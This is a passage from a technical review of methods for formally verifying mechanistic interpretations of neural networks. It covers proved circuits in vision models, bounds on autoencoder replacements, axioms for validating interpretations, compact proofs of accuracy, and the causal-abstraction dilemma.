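One pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. The XOR network lacks this property because v1 alone is valid but v1 and v2 together are not. Hadad and colleagues prove that the property holds when the verifier checks input and patching robustness together, under two conditions. The patching region must contain the input region, and any mixture of component values from different inputs must also occur on some single input. Network 1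 fails the second condition because u is 0 on 0000 and v is 1 on 1100, but no input gives both values.

To find the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks the agreement. If a valid circuit always stays valid when components are added, then every valid circuit contains at least one component from each blocking set. The size of the smallest selection that meets this condition is a lower limit on circuit size. The experiments considered blocking sets of up to three components, and some circuits from the basic algorithm matched this limit.

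These results depend on complete checks. If a verifier runs out of time and the algorithm keeps the component, the agreement is still proved, but the circuit may be larger than necessary.

### Proved circuits in vision models

The experiments used α,β-CROWN on small image networks. A component was a neuron for MNIST digits and an image filter for the other datasets. Hadad and colleagues ran the basic algorithm with sampled inputs and then with proofs over a region around the inputs.

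| Dataset | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Sampled circuits that are robust on the region | Average time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 s |
| traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet runway images | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 s |

All the proved circuits are robust because the algorithm builds them that way. The useful finding is that they need only 0.7 to 3.2 more components on average. But the proofs took thousands of times more computation than sampling, which took less than half a second.

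Patching gave similar results. Between 38% and 58% of the circuits found with zero patching were robust to other patches, as were between 33% and 63% of those found by patching with average values. On MNIST, the proved circuits were slightly smaller, averaging 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for zero patching and 19.2 for average values.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead proves that the search for a circuit selects the same components under limited changes to the set of examples used in the search. This does not guarantee that the circuit agrees with the network on new inputs, although these circuits were up to 56% more accurate than those from standard methods.

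None of these guarantees describes what the components compute. In the XOR network, v1 alone gives the right output, and so does the pair v2 and v4, but one circuit copies x2 and the other reconstructs it from x1.

### Replacements for layers of a language model

For large language models, researchers often interpret a second network trained to imitate part of the model. A sparse autoencoder reproduces a layer's activations, and a transcoder reproduces the output of one of the model's processing steps. Both use many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label these features by looking at the texts that activate them.

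*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses a verifier to compute an upper bound on the difference between a layer and its replacement over a continuous region. For an autoencoder on an early layer of the 2019 language model GPT-2, the typical bound was below 1 for every number in the layer's output. But replacing words with synonyms changed the model's own activations by similar amounts. Both the bounds and the largest differences that attacks found were larger for later layers, so the verifier's looseness does not explain the whole increase in the bounds.

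Training one layer's autoencoder to reduce the verifier's bound cut that bound by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20. Stability alone would not be enough, because a replacement whose features never change is stable but gives no information about the model. The proofs also cover only one layer at a time. Each region encloses activations observed on altered sentences, so the bounds do not yet extend from the input text to the output.

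### Axioms for each step of an interpretation

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set out axioms for comparing a network with a readable program, step by step. The comparison needs two translations. An abstraction function α reads the program's values from the network's activations, and a concretization function γ turns the program's values back into activations. Each axiom requires two results to be equal with probability at least 1 − ε on a random input:

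| Axiom | Results to compare |
|---|---|
| prefix equivalence | the value α reads after step i of the network, and the program's value after its own first i steps |
| component equivalence | the value α reads after step i, and the result of the program's step i on the value α reads just before it |
| prefix replaceability | the network's normal output, and its output when the program carries out the first i steps |
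| component replaceability | the network's normal output, and its output when the program carries out only step i |

Testing components separately is not enough because their errors can accumulate. If ten components each disagree on up to 10% of inputs, the limits add up to 100%, so they guarantee nothing about the complete program.

The main example is a two-layer transformer that decides whether a formula is satisfiable. Each formula has ten clauses of two literals and at most five variables, and the network was right on 99.76% of test formulas. According to the proposed program, the first block parses the text into a list of clauses. In the second block, 34 hidden neurons evaluate the formula under various true/false assignments, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of them is active.

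Palumbo and colleagues described these neurons in two ways. In the simple description, a neuron is active if at least one assignment on a list makes the formula true. The more complex description uses a decision tree, so some assignments can also prevent activation. The table gives upper limits on ε with 95% confidence.

| Part and description | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |
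|---|---|---|---|---|
| first block | 0.004% | 0.004% | 4.18% | 4.18% |
| hidden neurons, lists | 30.9% | 30.9% | 0.29% | 0.29% |
| hidden neurons, trees | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.28% | 1.28% |
| output, after lists | 0.29% | 0.43% | 0.29% | 0.43% |
| output, after trees | 1.28% | 0.43% | 1.28% | 0.43% |

The lists predict the output better than the trees do, but they are wrong about the neurons' states on up to 31% of formulas. Someone who compared only outputs would therefore choose the lists, even though the trees predict the neurons better.

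All these figures come from tests. The 0.004% limit follows from 80,000 test formulas with no disagreement, by the same calculation as for 300 clean tests. The limits are one-sided, but the disagreements can go in either direction.

The results also depend on the translations. If the order of the two literals in a clause matters, the first block's error rises from 0.004% to 84.9%. For the hidden neurons, γ has to set active neurons to 2, well above the threshold of 0.5 that α uses. Without this amplification, replacing the neurons changes up to 24.9% of outputs with the trees and 13.5% with the lists.

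Palumbo and colleagues also tested a published interpretation of a network that adds two numbers modulo 113. They found no disagreements and reported an ε of 0.03%. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so they could all be checked without statistics. The result also relies on treating two intermediate values as equal if they have the same effect on later steps. When they instead rounded the values of the second step to one decimal place, ε was 1.

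### Planning the number of interventions

He and colleagues calculate how many interventions are needed to test a claim about a mechanism. Their claims are one-sided, such as "some set of at most three attention heads carries the answer more than 90% of the time". An attention head is a component that moves information between words. A test may accept a false claim with probability at most α, which here is an error level, not a translation function.

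The number of trials needed depends on D\*, the average information one trial gives for distinguishing the real mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. If D\* is zero, no amount of data can support the claim. Otherwise, a test that is sure to succeed eventually needs at least ln(1/α)/D\* trials on average. If a formula has no counterexamples and the claim is that they make up less than 1% of inputs, D\* is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. With α = 5%, the minimum is 298 trials, which matches the earlier figure of about 300.

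In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits, and resource use stayed within the range they had registered beforehand in 89% of the audits. These models are much larger than any in the experiments with proved circuits, but the claims concern success rates over a set of prompts, and each has a small chance of being false.

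### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to turn an interpretation of a network into a proved lower bound on its accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a different random seed, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy. In each network, a single attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the one with the most weight. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4.

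A program computes the bound from the weights, and the bound provably never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. For parts of the network that the interpretation does not explain, the program assumes worst-case values. It counts a sequence as correct only if the network would still be right under these assumptions, so the sequences it accepts are an under-approximation of those on which the network is right.

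The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million. A shorter one uses the network's structure to show that it only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs bound parts of the computation separately. Gross and colleagues compared 102 strategies, including these:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
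| run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| bound parts separately, with averages moved between them | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| bound parts separately, without moving averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Checking the restricted sequences takes about four million times fewer operations than running every sequence, and it lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. The shorter proofs lower it by much more.

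Moving averages from one part to another helps tighten the lower bound when both parts depend on the same number. Suppose that number is either 1 or 2, and the parts contribute 5 and −5 to a score when it is 1, and 0 each when it is 2. The score is always 0, but adding the lowest value of each part gives a lower bound of −5. If we first move the portion of the second contribution that depends on the shared number into the first, the bound becomes 0.

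Small errors can also grow when a proof combines them. The attention weights come from multiplying four matrices. One component of the product is about 620 times as large as the next, so simplifying the product causes little error. But if the proof simplifies each matrix separately and assumes the errors combine in the worst way, the error bound becomes orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy bound becomes useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small in a network.

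The evidence for the interpretation is that it makes a short proof possible. A high bound alone does not prove the interpretation right, because running the network on every sequence gives the best bound without any interpretation. Among proofs of similar length, the bound tended to be higher for networks whose attention matrix was closer to the simple one.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the approach to networks that learn operations such as combining two rearrangements of five objects. Its more complete interpretation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier interpretations did. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to judge explanations from any method, with the bound as the measure of accuracy and the proof's length as the measure of simplicity. But researchers have written the proofs by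 hand, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to using larger models. It proposes deriving the proofs from a crosscoder, a sparse network that represents several layers with one set of features.

### Can any algorithm be mapped onto any network?

Causal abstraction is a common standard for claims about mechanisms. An alignment map translates a layer's activations into new variables, some of which represent a variable of the proposed algorithm. Researchers replace the values of those new variables with their values from another input, translate the result back into activations and run the rest of the network. They make the same replacement in the algorithm and measure how often the two outputs agree.

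Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this standard is vacuous if the map can be any reversible function. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task has a perfect alignment with every network:

| Assumption | Where it holds or fails |
|---|---|
| It is possible to list all inputs, even if the list is infinite. | holds for texts and digital images |
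| Different inputs give different activations in every layer. | almost certain for a new transformer that computes with exact real numbers |
| Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output. | can fail in theory, but seems to hold for language models |
| The network has enough neurons, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables. | likely for large networks |
| The network solves the task. | a matter of choosing which networks to study |

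The map can work roughly like a lookup table. The activations identify the input, so the map can assign them the value the algorithm would have computed. After a replacement, the map can select activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires.

The second assumption rules out Network 1. Inputs 0110 and 1000 both give u = 1, v = 0 and d = 0, but p in Network 2 is 1 on 0110 and 0 on 1000, so no map can recover p from u, v and d. Network 2's algorithm therefore does not fit Network 1.

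Experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond the theorem. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a flexible map, the proposed algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialized language models, even though the models could not do the task.

Sutter and colleagues give several replies to their own objection. The theorem proves that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. The learned map failed on test sentences with names absent from training, so testing on new kinds of input can expose some lookup tables. Another option is to allow only linear maps, which matched the largest of these language models well only after the model had been trained. But this assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and evidence suggests that some networks do not. Linear maps were also sometimes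 more accurate than the network itself, so they too may learn part of the task.

The same objection applies to the four axioms if α and γ can be arbitrary functions, because lookup tables could then satisfy the axioms for any program with the right outputs. Palumbo and colleagues' α for the hidden neurons only checks whether each activation exceeds 0.5, so it has little capacity to act as a lookup table. Proved circuits and accuracy bounds do not use an alignment map, so the theorem does not affect them.

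Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying that algorithm. They create variants of one network by changing components that do not affect its behaviour, then test whether these variants resemble each other more than they resemble the other network. In tests on 600 networks built from six known algorithms, networks with the same algorithm scored high on this measure. Networks that sorted their input had an average similarity of 0.01 out of 1 to networks that counted its elements. The comparison uses linear maps between activations, so it also depends on how the networks store information.
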